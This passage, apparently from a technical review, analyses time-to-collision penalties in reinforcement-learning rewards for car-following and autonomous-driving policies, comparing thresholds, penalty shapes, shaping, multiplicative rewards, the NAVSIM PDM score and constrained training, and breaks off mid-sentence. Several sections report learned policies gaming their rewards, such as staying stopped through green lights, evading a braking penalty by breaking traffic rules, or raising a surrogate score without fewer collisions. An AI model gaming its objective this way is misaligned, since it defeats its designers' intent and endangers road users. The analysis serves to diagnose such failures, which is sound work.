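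This improvement is large, but the test used the same measure that the reward penalised. The paper also doesn't test a version without the TTC term, so it doesn't show that this term caused the improvement. The headway term may explain much of it, because a policy that holds a steady headway seldom closes quickly on the vehicle ahead. By the end of training the policy scored about 0.64 points per step, almost exactly the peak of the headway term. Each simulated event starts from the recorded gap and speeds, so some of the remaining 8% may come from dangerous starting positions rather than the policy's driving.

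Later tests on other roads were less favourable. *FollowNet* (2023), a benchmark with five sets of recorded traffic, showed that learned car-following models reproduced human spacing better than traditional formulas, but that the traditional formulas could avoid all collisions once calibrated. *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Ma and Lai, 2024) reports that, in the same benchmark, the model of Zhu and colleagues never crashed but gave an uncomfortable ride on several datasets and had high safety risks on some.

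### What a good headway can make up for

Because the reward is a sum, a good headway can offset a low TTC. At a TTC of 3.65 seconds, the safety term is −0.65, which cancels the highest possible headway reward. The step then scores zero, the same as a step in which the vehicle is not closing on the vehicle ahead but earns nothing for headway.

For example, an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 25 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at about 13 m/s, has an ideal headway and a TTC of about 3.65 seconds. It scores about the same as a vehicle following 100 metres behind another at equal speed. Most people would call the second vehicle safer, although the first needs to brake at only about 1 m/s² to avoid a collision.

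Scene A from the previous section, where the ego vehicle follows 10 metres behind another at 30 m/s, is more worrying. TTC is infinite, so there is no safety penalty. The headway reward is about 0.006 points, practically the same as at 150 metres, so the vehicle misses out on 0.65 points per step at either distance. The lognormal curve also gives equal scores to half and double the ideal headway. A vehicle with a headway of 0.63 seconds, short enough for a fine in Germany, gets the same reward as one at 2.5 seconds.

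This happens because the reward uses headway to measure efficiency. Elsewhere, headway is a safety measure with legal limits. Criticality Metrics' *Time Headway (THW)*, an online reference page, lists the German and Swedish limits given earlier, along with recommended headways of 3 seconds in Sweden and 2 in Austria, where fines apply below 0.4 seconds. The reward's peak of 1.3 seconds is legal in all three countries but shorter than any of them recommends. To make headway count for safety, a designer needs a curve that drops much faster at short headways, or a separate penalty for them.

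Later versions of the reward have changed the balance between safety and spacing, mostly in favour of spacing. The table gives the TTC at which the safety penalty cancels the largest spacing reward, using each paper's own weights and ignoring all other terms.

| Reward | TTC threshold | Largest spacing reward | TTC at which they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2019 | 7 s | 0.65 | 3.65 s |
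| Zhu and colleagues, 2020 version | 4 s | 0.65 | 2.1 s |
| *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, fast mode | 2 s | 1.95 | 0.75 s |
| *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* | 4 s | 1.5 | 0 s |

The last row describes the 2025 paper on signalised intersections. The paper keeps the general design of a TTC penalty, a lognormal spacing reward and a comfort penalty, but replaces the logarithm with the capped quadratic described earlier, which never goes below −1. It also rewards distance instead of headway, because headway grows without limit as a vehicle slows to a stop in a queue. The ideal gap is 2 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds at the current speed.

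The largest spacing reward and the largest TTC penalty are now equal, so a vehicle at the ideal gap never gets a negative total from these two terms. At 15 m/s the ideal gap is 24.5 metres. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, TTC is 1.6 seconds and the two terms still add up to +0.25 points. But stopping in 24.5 metres requires braking at 4.6 m/s², and the paper's vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². It is about to crash, and only the rewards at later steps can reflect that.

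The next penalty is 50 points for a collision, and the paper also adds a rule that forces full braking when the gap falls below a safe distance. These two, rather than the TTC term, have to prevent crashes. In the test on recorded lead vehicles, the policies never collided and kept shorter gaps than the human drivers, with about the same TTC values. The lack of improvement in TTC is what one would expect from the weaker TTC penalty, but the penalty may not be the reason, because the data and several other reward terms also differ from those of Zhu and colleagues.

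### Choosing a threshold

Zhu and colleagues set the limit at 7 seconds, the 10th percentile of the TTC values in their own data, instead of choosing among the published thresholds of 1.5 to 5 seconds.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of recorded human TTCs keeps the penalty from applying constantly or almost never, as long as the policy drives roughly like the people in the data. But a percentile measures how common a TTC is, not how dangerous it is. If the recorded drivers were reckless, the 10th percentile would be lower and the penalty would start only at shorter TTCs. Recordings from a different road or hour could also change the threshold, even if the risk at a given TTC stayed the same.

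In the paper's 2020 journal version, the threshold changed to 4 seconds. Zhu and colleagues had tried thresholds from 1 to 9 seconds, found that the choice made no huge difference to the final driving, and kept the one with the best overall performance. This is evidence that designers can spend less effort on the exact number. However, the 2020 version also includes a collision-avoidance rule that overrides the policy during both training and testing, which could hide the harm from a poor threshold. The finding also comes from ordinary motorway recordings, which contain few emergencies.

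No single TTC threshold can suit all speeds, as a routine stop shows. Suppose a vehicle brakes steadily at b m/s² and comes to rest g metres behind a stationary queue. When its speed is v, the remaining gap is g + v²/2b, so

$$TTC = \frac{g}{v} + \frac{v}{2b}, \qquad TTC_{min} = \sqrt{\frac{2g}{b}}$$

Even the lowest published TTC threshold, 1.5 seconds, is too strict in a queue, yet it triggers far too late on a motorway. When a car brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² and stops 2 metres behind a stationary vehicle, its TTC drops to 1.4 seconds just before it stops, when it is moving at less than 3 m/s, so the threshold penalises the stop. At 30 m/s, a TTC of 1.5 seconds to a stationary vehicle leaves 45 metres. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 10 m/s², which few cars can achieve even on a dry road.

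### Thresholds that change with the situation

Liu and colleagues object to the fixed TTC threshold for this reason, and also because TTC misses tailgating at nearly equal speed. They replace it with a headway threshold that the simulator recalculates at every step. It starts from the highest speed at which the ego vehicle could still slow to the lead vehicle's speed within the current gap S, braking at 3 m/s². That speed is the lead vehicle's speed plus the square root of 2 × 3 × S. Dividing the gap by it gives the threshold:

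$$H_T = \frac{S}{v_{lead} + \sqrt{2 \cdot 3 \cdot S}}$$

If the actual headway H is below H_T, the penalty is log(H/H_T). Otherwise it is zero.

This threshold works well where plain headway fails, because it accounts for the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, its headway is 2 seconds and H_T is 3.2 seconds, so the penalty applies. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 30 m/s, the headway is still 2 seconds but H_T drops to 1.2 seconds, so there is no penalty.

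The condition H < H_T is algebraically equivalent to a required deceleration (DRAC) above 3 m/s², so the adaptive headway threshold is a fixed DRAC threshold. It therefore shares DRAC's weakness of assuming that the lead vehicle keeps its speed. In Scene A, H_T is 0.26 seconds and the headway is 0.33, so the threshold doesn't penalise tailgating at 10 metres, the kind of case Liu and colleagues wanted to fix. Only the lognormal efficiency term, which they kept, still discourages it.

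The penalty is also mild. Just before a vehicle at 25 m/s hits one at 20 m/s, the penalty is only about 0.22 points per step, compared with 1 point for the collision itself.

Even so, the new term led to fewer collisions in tests. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same San Francisco recordings and ran them on 1,881 events from HighD, a set of German motorway recordings made by drone. The models with the reward of Zhu and colleagues collided in 15 events on average, and those with the adaptive threshold in 8.5. Liu and colleagues report training five models of each kind, but five whole numbers cannot average 8.5, so it is unclear how many models that average covers. When they added a limit on jerk to the same reward, the average rose to 43.25.

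They also exaggerated the speed changes of the lead vehicles in the San Francisco test set. With the speed range stretched by 50%, the baseline had 2.4 collisions in the worst case and the adaptive version had none. At 90%, the baseline had 47.2 collisions in the worst case and the adaptive version had 46.0. So the adaptive threshold seems to help in moderately unfamiliar traffic, but hardly at all in the worst cases under extreme conditions.

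### Steps, logarithms and inverses

Below the threshold, the designer has to decide how the penalty grows. A step is the simplest choice: nothing above the threshold and a constant fine below it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*, use an inverse instead:

$$R_{TTC} = 1 - \frac{3}{TTC}$$

This term is negative below 3 seconds, zero at 3 seconds and positive above. The table compares it with a one-point step at 3 seconds, Zhu and colleagues' logarithmic term, and the capped quadratic with its 4-second threshold.

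| TTC | Logarithm (7 s) | Inverse (sign change at 3 s) | Step (below 3 s) | Capped quadratic (4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | −0.15 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 s | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 1 s | −1.95 | −2.00 | −1 | −0.94 |
| 0.1 s | −4.25 | −29.00 | −1 | −1.00 |

A step penalty gives the learner no guidance except at the threshold. A vehicle at a TTC of 1 second gains nothing by improving to 2 seconds, and one at 3.1 seconds has no reason to keep further away. The threshold can also cause unwanted behaviour. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* at first penalised its vehicle for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. With a long distance, the vehicle stopped too early; with a shorter one, it learned to evade the penalty entirely and broke the traffic rules. Placing an invisible vehicle of zero length at the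 stop line solved this, because the gradual car-following terms then applied there too.

The capped quadratic has the opposite problem from the inverse, because it is steep near the threshold and almost flat near a collision. Raising TTC from 0.5 to 1 second gains 0.05 points with the quadratic, 0.69 with the logarithm and 3 with the inverse. The quadratic therefore gives a learner the least incentive to raise TTC when the danger is greatest, so the learner has to rely on the collision penalty.

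In the roundabout reward, the values above the threshold also matter. The term approaches +1 when nothing is getting closer, which is worth 0.42 points per step after weighting. Reaching the correct exit earns 1 point once, so three such steps are worth more than arriving. The return settled at around 1,000 in training, so the arrival bonus was a tiny part of it. A bonus for every safe step rewards the vehicle for spending time on the road, and the speed reward has to counteract this. A penalty that never rises above zero avoids the problem.

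Yuan and colleagues tested three learning algorithms with this reward. The best had about 0.27 collisions per 1,000 time steps and the worst about 0.57. Since all three used the same TTC term, the results don't show whether the inverse shape is better than other shapes.

### How the penalty adds up over time

The learner maximises the return, so the penalty for a whole drive matters more than the penalty at any moment. Under the logarithmic penalty of Zhu and colleagues, with steps of 0.1 seconds, ten seconds at a TTC of 5 seconds adds up to a penalty of 100 × 0.336 = 33.6, while one second at a TTC of 1 second adds up to 10 × 1.95 = 19.5.

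The event with the smaller penalty is much more dangerous. A vehicle that holds TTC at 5 seconds slows gradually. If it starts 100 metres back with a closing speed of 20 m/s, after ten seconds it is 13.5 metres back and closing at 2.7 m/s. It never has to brake harder than 4 m/s² if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. A vehicle at a TTC of 1 second might be 5 metres back and closing at 5 m/s, where a one-second delay in braking means a crash.

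The summed penalty may not even distinguish stopping from crashing. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 70 metres from a stationary queue, so TTC is 7 seconds. It can brake gently and stop 2 metres short, brake late and hard and stop at the same place, or not brake at all. The table gives the total penalty for each approach under three penalty shapes, with ten steps a second and no other reward terms.

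| Approach | Lowest TTC | Logarithm, log(7/TTC) | Inverse, 1/TTC | Squared inverse, 1/TTC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 2.0 s | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 1.2 s | 76 | 36 | 20 |
| Doesn't brake and hits the queue | 0 s | 70 | No upper limit | No upper limit |

With the logarithm, the crash receives the smallest total penalty of the three. The penalty grows without limit as TTC approaches zero, but so slowly that the short time the vehicle spends near zero adds little to the total, unless a time step falls exactly on the impact. The careful driver accumulates a larger penalty because a gentle stop takes longer. A policy trained on the full reward would not necessarily learn to crash, since it would lose its headway reward afterwards. But the 2019 reward has no separate collision penalty, and the TTC term alone is a poor substitute for one.

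The inverse separates the crash from the two stops, but it gives both stops the same total. 1/TTC is the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the gap shrinks. Its sum over an approach in which the gap only shrinks therefore depends only on the first and last gaps. A reward with this shape discourages the vehicle from ending up close to another one, but without discounting, the penalty is the same however the vehicle got there. The squared inverse is the only one of the three that ranks all three approaches correctly.

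Discounting by 0.99 per step, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2019, changes the logarithm's totals to about 40 points for the gentle stop, 44 for the hard one and 42 for the crash. The stops are now in the right order, but the differences are small. The ten seconds at a TTC of 5 seconds still receive a larger penalty than the one second at a TTC of 1 second (21.3 against 18.6). With a factor of 0.90, which Liu and colleagues used for their baseline, the order reverses (3.4 against 12.7). But a crash three seconds away then counts for only about 4% of its penalty, so the learner has little reason to brake early.

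The length of a time step also affects the balance between penalties for close calls and crashes. The signalised-intersection simulator runs at 0.04 seconds per step and the passenger-directed one at 1 second, so ten seconds of driving produces 250 penalties in the first and 10 in the second, while a crash produces one in both. In the signalised-intersection reward, before weighting, the 50-point crash penalty equals the total penalty for two seconds at the worst TTC. With 1-second steps, it would equal the total for fifty seconds. To keep the same balance in another simulator, anyone copying a reward should multiply the per-step penalties by the new step length divided by the old one.

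### Ways to fix the sum

One remedy is to penalise only the lowest TTC of the drive. Applying the logarithm once, at the end, gives a penalty of 1.25 points for the gentle stop and 1.80 for the hard stop, however long each takes. But this signal is as sparse as a collision penalty. It also leaves later, less severe close calls unpenalised, so once the TTC has fallen to 1 second, the reward does not discourage a second close call at 1.2 seconds.

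A designer can restore part of the guidance by adding only the increase in penalty each time TTC reaches a new low. Without discounting, these increases add up to the same total as a single penalty on the episode's lowest TTC. The policy then needs the lowest TTC so far as an input, because otherwise the same inputs can lead to different rewards. This version still ignores repeated close calls that don't set a new low.

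Another common remedy is to cap the penalty. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) penalises the squared difference between the ego vehicle's speed and the speed that would give the desired time gap, up to a fixed maximum. A cap keeps one extreme value from dominating the learning. Penalties based on the logarithm or inverse of TTC need some form of cap, because they have no finite value at a TTC of zero. The drawback is that all speed errors large enough to reach the cap receive the same penalty, so a vehicle gains nothing by slightly reducing an error that is well beyond that point.

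Capping also worsens the problem with long, mild exposure, because it reduces the penalty for short, severe events but not for mild ones. The table below shows several penalties for the two earlier examples, without discounting.

| Penalty | Ten seconds at TTC 5 s | One second at TTC 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, 7 s threshold | 33.6 | 19.5 |
| Capped quadratic, 7 s threshold | 49.0 | 9.8 |
| Logarithm, 4 s threshold | 0 | 13.9 |
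| Inverse, 7/TTC − 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Square of that inverse | 16 | 360 |
| Logarithm of the lowest TTC only, 7 s threshold | 0.34 | 1.95 |

Lowering the threshold to 4 seconds removes the penalty for the mild case. It also makes the penalty start later as a vehicle approaches a hazard, which matters most at high speed, when the vehicle needs the longest distance to stop.

A steeper penalty ranks the two cases correctly and still gives the learner a signal at every step, but a few extreme values can dominate training. With the squared inverse, a single step at a TTC of 0.1 seconds adds a penalty of 4,761 points, about 300 times the total for the ten seconds at a TTC of 5 seconds. Measurement errors also have large effects when TTC is low, so a steep penalty is riskier with recorded traffic than in a simulator.

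For a car-following policy trained in simulation, a reasonable starting point is a steep penalty capped at a TTC well below 1 second, plus a separate collision penalty large enough that no approach to a queue is penalized more than hitting it. The designer can check this last condition before training by adding up the reward for a gentle stop, a hard stop and a crash, as in the table above. None of the papers discussed here reports such a check, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet and would have revealed the weakness of the logarithm in 2019.

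## Combining the penalty with progress, comfort and collisions

A TTC penalty with a sensible threshold and shape can still lead to bad driving if its weight is too large or too small relative to the rest of the reward. Designers usually add the terms in a weighted sum, turn the penalty into potential-based shaping, multiply the progress reward by a safety factor, or limit how often TTC may fall too low and let the training process find the weight.

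Four imaginary drives show how much this choice matters. The fast drive completes the whole route with one close call halfway. The careful drive completes 90% with no close calls. The clumsy drive, typical of early training, completes 20% with six close calls, the first within a few metres of the start. The parked vehicle never moves. Each percent of the route earns one point, there is no discounting, nobody crashes, and all four drives start and end on an empty road.

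| Way of combining | Fast | Careful | Clumsy | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 5 points off per close call | 95 | 90 | −10 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, 20 points off per close call | 80 | 90 | −100 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping, any weight | 100 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Multiplication, progress halved after the first close call | 75 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Constraint, multiplier currently 15 points per drive with a close call | 85 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

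The fast drive ranks above the careful one in some rows and below it in others. The rows also differ in whether clumsy driving ranks above parking, which matters most early in training, when every policy drives clumsily.

### Weighted sum

Most of the rewards described so far are weighted sums:

$$r = w_{prog}\,r_{prog} - w_{TTC}\,P_{TTC} - w_{comf}\,P_{comf} - w_{coll}\,P_{coll}$$

Here r_prog is the reward for progress, each P is a penalty and each w is its weight. The weights determine how much extra progress offsets a close call. The fast drive covers 10 percentage points more of the route than the careful one, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a close call is equivalent to less than 10 points of progress. The method doesn't determine this value, so the designer has to choose it.

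Raising the penalty weight gives the careful drive the highest score, but it also increases what a policy early in training can gain by staying parked. A policy that scores −100 for clumsy driving can gain 100 points by parking. Once it has learned to park, any small attempt to drive lowers its score, even though the careful drive would earn 90. Parking is then a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a much better one exists. A progress term, which *DriveMind*'s penalty-only baseline lacked, does not always prevent this.

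A summed reward can also encourage unintended behaviour. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a driving policy from 2021 whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. A rule-based planner supplies the desired values. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so the vehicle receives the full speed reward for standing still. Traffic lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green phase until the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down when it approached a green light.

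### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential. The learner then receives an extra reward for each move from a situation s to the next one, s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

γ is the discount factor. A designer could, for example, set the potential to zero when TTC is 4 seconds or more and to 10 × (TTC/4 − 1) below that, which gives −5 at 2 seconds and −7.5 at 1 second. Leaving out discounting, a vehicle that brakes and raises its TTC from 2 to 2.1 seconds immediately gains 0.25 points, and one that lets TTC slip from 2.1 to 2 seconds loses the same amount. The learner gets this feedback long before any crash, which is how shaping can speed up learning.

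Over a whole drive, however, the extra rewards cancel out. The first two steps contribute

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the situation in the middle has disappeared. The same thing happens at every later step, so a drive of T steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

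If the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the drive started, not on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the ranking of policies does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. The TTC penalty of Zhu and colleagues is such a term, because it subtracts reward at each step with a low TTC and never adds any back.

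With a potential, a close call adds no net penalty. A vehicle whose TTC falls to 1 second loses 7.5 points on the way down and regains them as TTC recovers. With a discount factor of 0.99, the points it regains later count for less, but the formula also adds 0.075 points for every step the vehicle stays at a TTC of 1 second, which exactly makes up the difference.

So a TTC potential can help a policy learn faster, but it cannot widen the margins that the best policy keeps. That policy will still keep some distance, because other vehicles sometimes brake without warning and a crash lowers the reward, but it would keep the same distance without the potential. This suits a designer who sees the penalty only as a guide to learning. A designer who wants wider margins has to include them in the true reward and justify them as an outcome that matters in itself.

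The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, which training usually doesn't reach. Runs with and without shaping may well end with different margins simply because one got closer to the optimal policy.

A coding mistake can also easily break the guarantee, most likely at the end of the drive. Suppose a crash ends the drive at a TTC close to zero, where the potential is −10. Setting the final potential to zero gives the vehicle about 10 points at the moment of impact. These points only return what the vehicle lost on the way there, so the collision penalty has to discourage the crash separately. Leaving the final potential at −10 amounts to adding 10 points to the collision penalty, which is probably harmless.

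A time limit can cause a bigger problem. If the simulator stops after 15 seconds and the code keeps the last potential, the leftover term depends only on TTC at that instant, so the vehicle can tailgate for 14 seconds and avoid the penalty by opening a gap just before the end.

Omitting γ from the formula also breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 1% of the potential then remains at each step as an ordinary TTC penalty.

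### Multiplying progress by a safety factor

Jaeger and colleagues built their own reward around a single source of points, the percentage of the route that the vehicle completes in each step (RC):

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 when the vehicle breaks a soft rule. Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes reduces the reward to zero. Speeding reduces it gradually, reaching zero at 8 km/h over the limit. Major violations such as collisions end the drive, so the vehicle loses any further reward. T is an additional one-point penalty for collisions and running red lights. Jaeger and colleagues keep it small so that an untrained vehicle doesn't lose points just for setting off.

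TTC is among the soft rules, with a factor of 0.5. At each step the simulator projects every road user one second ahead at constant speed, in five intervals of 0.2 seconds. The factor applies if the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another road user's in this forecast. In effect this is a step penalty with a threshold of 1 second, lower than any in the previous section.

The 0.5 penalty is harsher than it looks because it lasts for 500 simulator steps, or 50 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s covers half of a 1 km CARLA training route, so it can lose 25 of the 100 available points for a single close call. The long duration also matters when the vehicle is standing still, because a factor applied for only one step would then have no progress to halve.

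Multiplying the reward terms removes much of the incentive to stay parked. Apart from the one-point penalty, no step can score below zero, so driving badly nearly always earns at least as much as not driving. *Beyond Policy Support* uses the same idea and never lets its TTC factor fall below 0.1. Jaeger and colleagues make a similar point about soft rules, such as comfort limits, that an untrained policy will inevitably break. The factors for these rules have to stay above zero, or the policy would receive no reward at all.

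When a reward multiplies progress by penalty factors, the penalties have no effect once the vehicle has no progress left to make. This problem came up when Jaeger and colleagues moved their reward to nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. Its drives always last 15 seconds, even if the vehicle finishes its route earlier, and the policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. To fix this, they added a constant bonus for every step without a terminal violation, worth 60 of the 100 available points. The TTC factor doesn't reduce this bonus, so in nuPlan a close call can lower the reward by at most 20 points. After a close call, the factor also applies there until the end of the drive, so a second close call doesn't lower the reward any further.

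### Does the product work better than the sum?

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with Roach's at two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of examples the learning algorithm averages over in each policy update. The table shows CARLA's driving score, which is route completion reduced for every infraction, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
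|---|---|---|
| Roach, summed | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Jaeger and colleagues, multiplied | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual mini-batch size of 256, the summed reward is clearly better than the multiplied reward. At 1,024 it performs far worse, because the policy gets stuck not driving on many routes, where it still earns good position and orientation rewards. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape a local optimum. Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million samples, the multiplied reward reached a driving score of 64, while a rule-based planner with privileged information about the test scenarios scored 73.

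This is good evidence that the multiplied reward works better with large batches. It is weaker evidence for multiplication itself, because the two rewards also differ in content: Roach's includes detailed hints from a rule-based planner, while the multiplied reward includes none. Jaeger and colleagues also did not train a version without the TTC factor, so its contribution is unknown.

Jaeger and colleagues' results on nuPlan also include a case where adding worked better. The overall nuPlan score is partly a weighted average of progress, TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort. In one version of the reward, they added these terms in the same proportions. They also doubled the training data to one billion samples. The table gives the results with replayed traffic.

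| nuPlan score (out of 100) | Multiplied penalties | Added terms, twice the data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 91.25 | 93.87 |
| No at-fault collisions | 97.36 | 97.23 |
| TTC | 92.04 | 93.47 |
| Progress | 94.44 | 96.14 |
| Comfort | 89.09 | 97.14 |

The TTC score rose by 1.4 points, but the collision score did not improve. The pattern was the same with reactive traffic. The differences are small and the extra data may explain some of them, but the results are consistent with a policy improving on the surrogate measure without getting better at avoiding collisions.

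Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend the added version in general. In nuPlan the vehicle starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot avoid driving, and if it stops, the replayed traffic may run into it. Neither is true in CARLA, where standing still gives perfect speed, comfort and TTC rewards, and the added version did worse in preliminary experiments.

### The PDM score

Multiplication and addition can also appear in the same formula. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that shows a driving model one moment of a real recorded drive and asks for a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator carries out the plan in log replay and computes the PDM score:

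$$PDMS = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\cdot EP + 5\cdot TTC + 2\cdot C}{12}$$

The parts are:

- NC, no at-fault collisions: 0 after a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 after one with a static object, otherwise 1. Which collisions count as the vehicle's fault is a question of whose risk the score includes.
- DAC, drivable-area compliance: 0 if the vehicle leaves the road, otherwise 1.
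- EP, ego progress: progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC: 0 or 1.
- C, comfort: 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits, otherwise 0.

The simulator runs the plan at ten steps a second. At each step it projects the ego vehicle forward at constant velocity and heading to find its TTC. The plan gets a TTC subscore of 0 if TTC falls below the threshold at any step, and 1 otherwise.

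| Plan (on the road and comfortable) | Calculation | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes TTC, full progress | (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 1.000 |
| Passes TTC, half progress | (2.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.792 |
| Passes TTC, no progress | (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.583 |
| Fails TTC, full progress | (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.583 |
| Fails TTC, no progress | (0 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.167 |
| Hits another road user | 0 × … | 0 |

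A plan that drives ahead quickly but fails TTC scores the same as one that stays still and passes. Any plan that passes TTC and makes some progress scores higher than every plan that fails, so the score strongly rewards staying above the threshold. Like any step penalty, it doesn't reward going further above the threshold, and it treats a dip below it that lasts a tenth of a second the same as one that lasts four seconds. If every available plan in a scene fails TTC, only progress and comfort can still add to the score, and the fastest plan that doesn't hit anything scores highest.

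The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from an earlier planner and competition. *NAVSIM* calls them reasonable and robust because the top three entries in its 2024 challenge would have kept their places with equal weights. But this only shows that the weights hardly matter for ranking finished models. A model trained on the score could learn to drive differently if the weights changed.

### Training on the PDM score

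Researchers designed the PDM score to evaluate driving models, but several recent models also train on it. *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it directly as a reward for a vision-language model that writes out its planned route. The paper adds three terms for the format of the answer, the choice of when to reason at length, and how close the planned route ends to where the human driver ended. The endpoint term is worth 1 point within 2 metres and drops in steps to 0.4 points between 6 and 10 metres.

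This makes the PDM score one term in a sum again, which reduces the influence of the TTC subscore. A plan that fails TTC but ends within 2 metres of the human endpoint scores 0.583 + 1 = 1.583 on these two terms. A plan that passes every test but stops 7 metres short scores at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the plan with the near miss gets the higher reward. This conflict may be rare, because a plan that ends where the human did will often pass TTC, as the human did.

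Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, avoid adding the two objectives. Their model chooses among a fixed set of candidate plans, and they train it towards a target probability for each one:

$$p_i \propto Sim_i^{\,w_1} \times PDMS_i^{\,w_2}$$

Sim measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's, and the two exponents are weights. (The paper writes this in an equivalent form with logarithms.) A plan that collides gets a probability of zero, even if it closely matches the human driver's. If the second exponent is 1, a plan that fails TTC but is otherwise perfect gets 58% of the probability of an equally human-like plan that passes. So the model learns to avoid collisions altogether, but failing TTC only makes a plan less likely. In a later training stage, Shang and colleagues pair a good plan with a bad one whose PDM score is below a cut-off. If that cut-off is above 0.583,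 every plan that fails TTC can serve as a bad example.

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce plans that match requested subscores, then requests high ones. At first, requesting higher scores led to aggressive plans that broke safety rules to gain progress. The best plans are often very similar to plans that break a rule, so a model that produces smooth variations can easily produce the unsafe ones. Part of the solution was to replace the single pass-or-fail TTC score with the projected time to collision at every step of the plan, which gives the model much more detail about how close each plan comes to failing.

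The finished model scores 90.1 for progress on the benchmark, against the 87.5 that Shang and colleagues report for human drivers. But it passes TTC in only 96% of scenes, while the humans pass in all of them. The humans have a perfect record because *NAVSIM* removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, and a plan that fails TTC cannot score above 0.583. The benchmark therefore contains no scenes in which a competent driver accepted a low TTC for a good reason, and a model trained on scenes filtered this way has no such examples to learn from.

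### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight for close calls, a designer can choose how many to allow. Suppose TTC may fall below 1.5 seconds in at most 2% of drives. The cost C of a drive is 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the limit d is 0.02. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest average return that keeps the average cost within the limit. The usual method turns this into a contest between the policy and a set of multipliers, one for each constraint k:

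$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

J_R is the policy's average return, J_C its average cost and λ the multiplier, which works like the weight in a weighted sum. The difference is that λ changes during training. After each batch of drives, the algorithm adjusts it by a small step η:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_{C_k}-d_k)\big)$$

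The multiplier rises if 10% of drives have a close call, which increases the penalty for close calls, and falls if only 1% do, which gives progress more relative weight.

A 2% limit on close calls is easier to discuss with a regulator or a safety team than a penalty weight of 15, but the learner will treat the limit as an allowance. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a toy world where an agent has to cross a grid with patches of lava and may step into lava at a rate of at most 1%. With their preferred method, the rate of violations rose towards the limit during training, which they count as a success because the agent used its allowance to reach the goal more often. A driving policy with a 2% limit on close calls would presumably do the same.

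A limit that the policy cannot meet is worse, because the multiplier keeps rising until hardly anything else in the objective matters. In dense traffic, for example, other drivers may cut in so often that no driver could keep close calls below 2%. Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible constraint can stall training, and they have no general method for choosing limits that are strict but achievable.

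### Constraints on NAVSIM

Girgis and colleagues tested constraints on the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, which uses an extended version of the PDM score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes the PDM score as a group of rule-based penalties multiplied by a weighted average of driving qualities. The extended score keeps this structure but adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, as well as two more terms in the average. TTC keeps its weight of 5, but the weights now total 16, so a plan that fails only TTC scores 0.688 instead of 0.583.

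The starting point was a vision-language model that had learned to imitate human driving. Girgis and colleagues then trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several plans for the same scene, 16 in this case. It scores each plan relative to the others:

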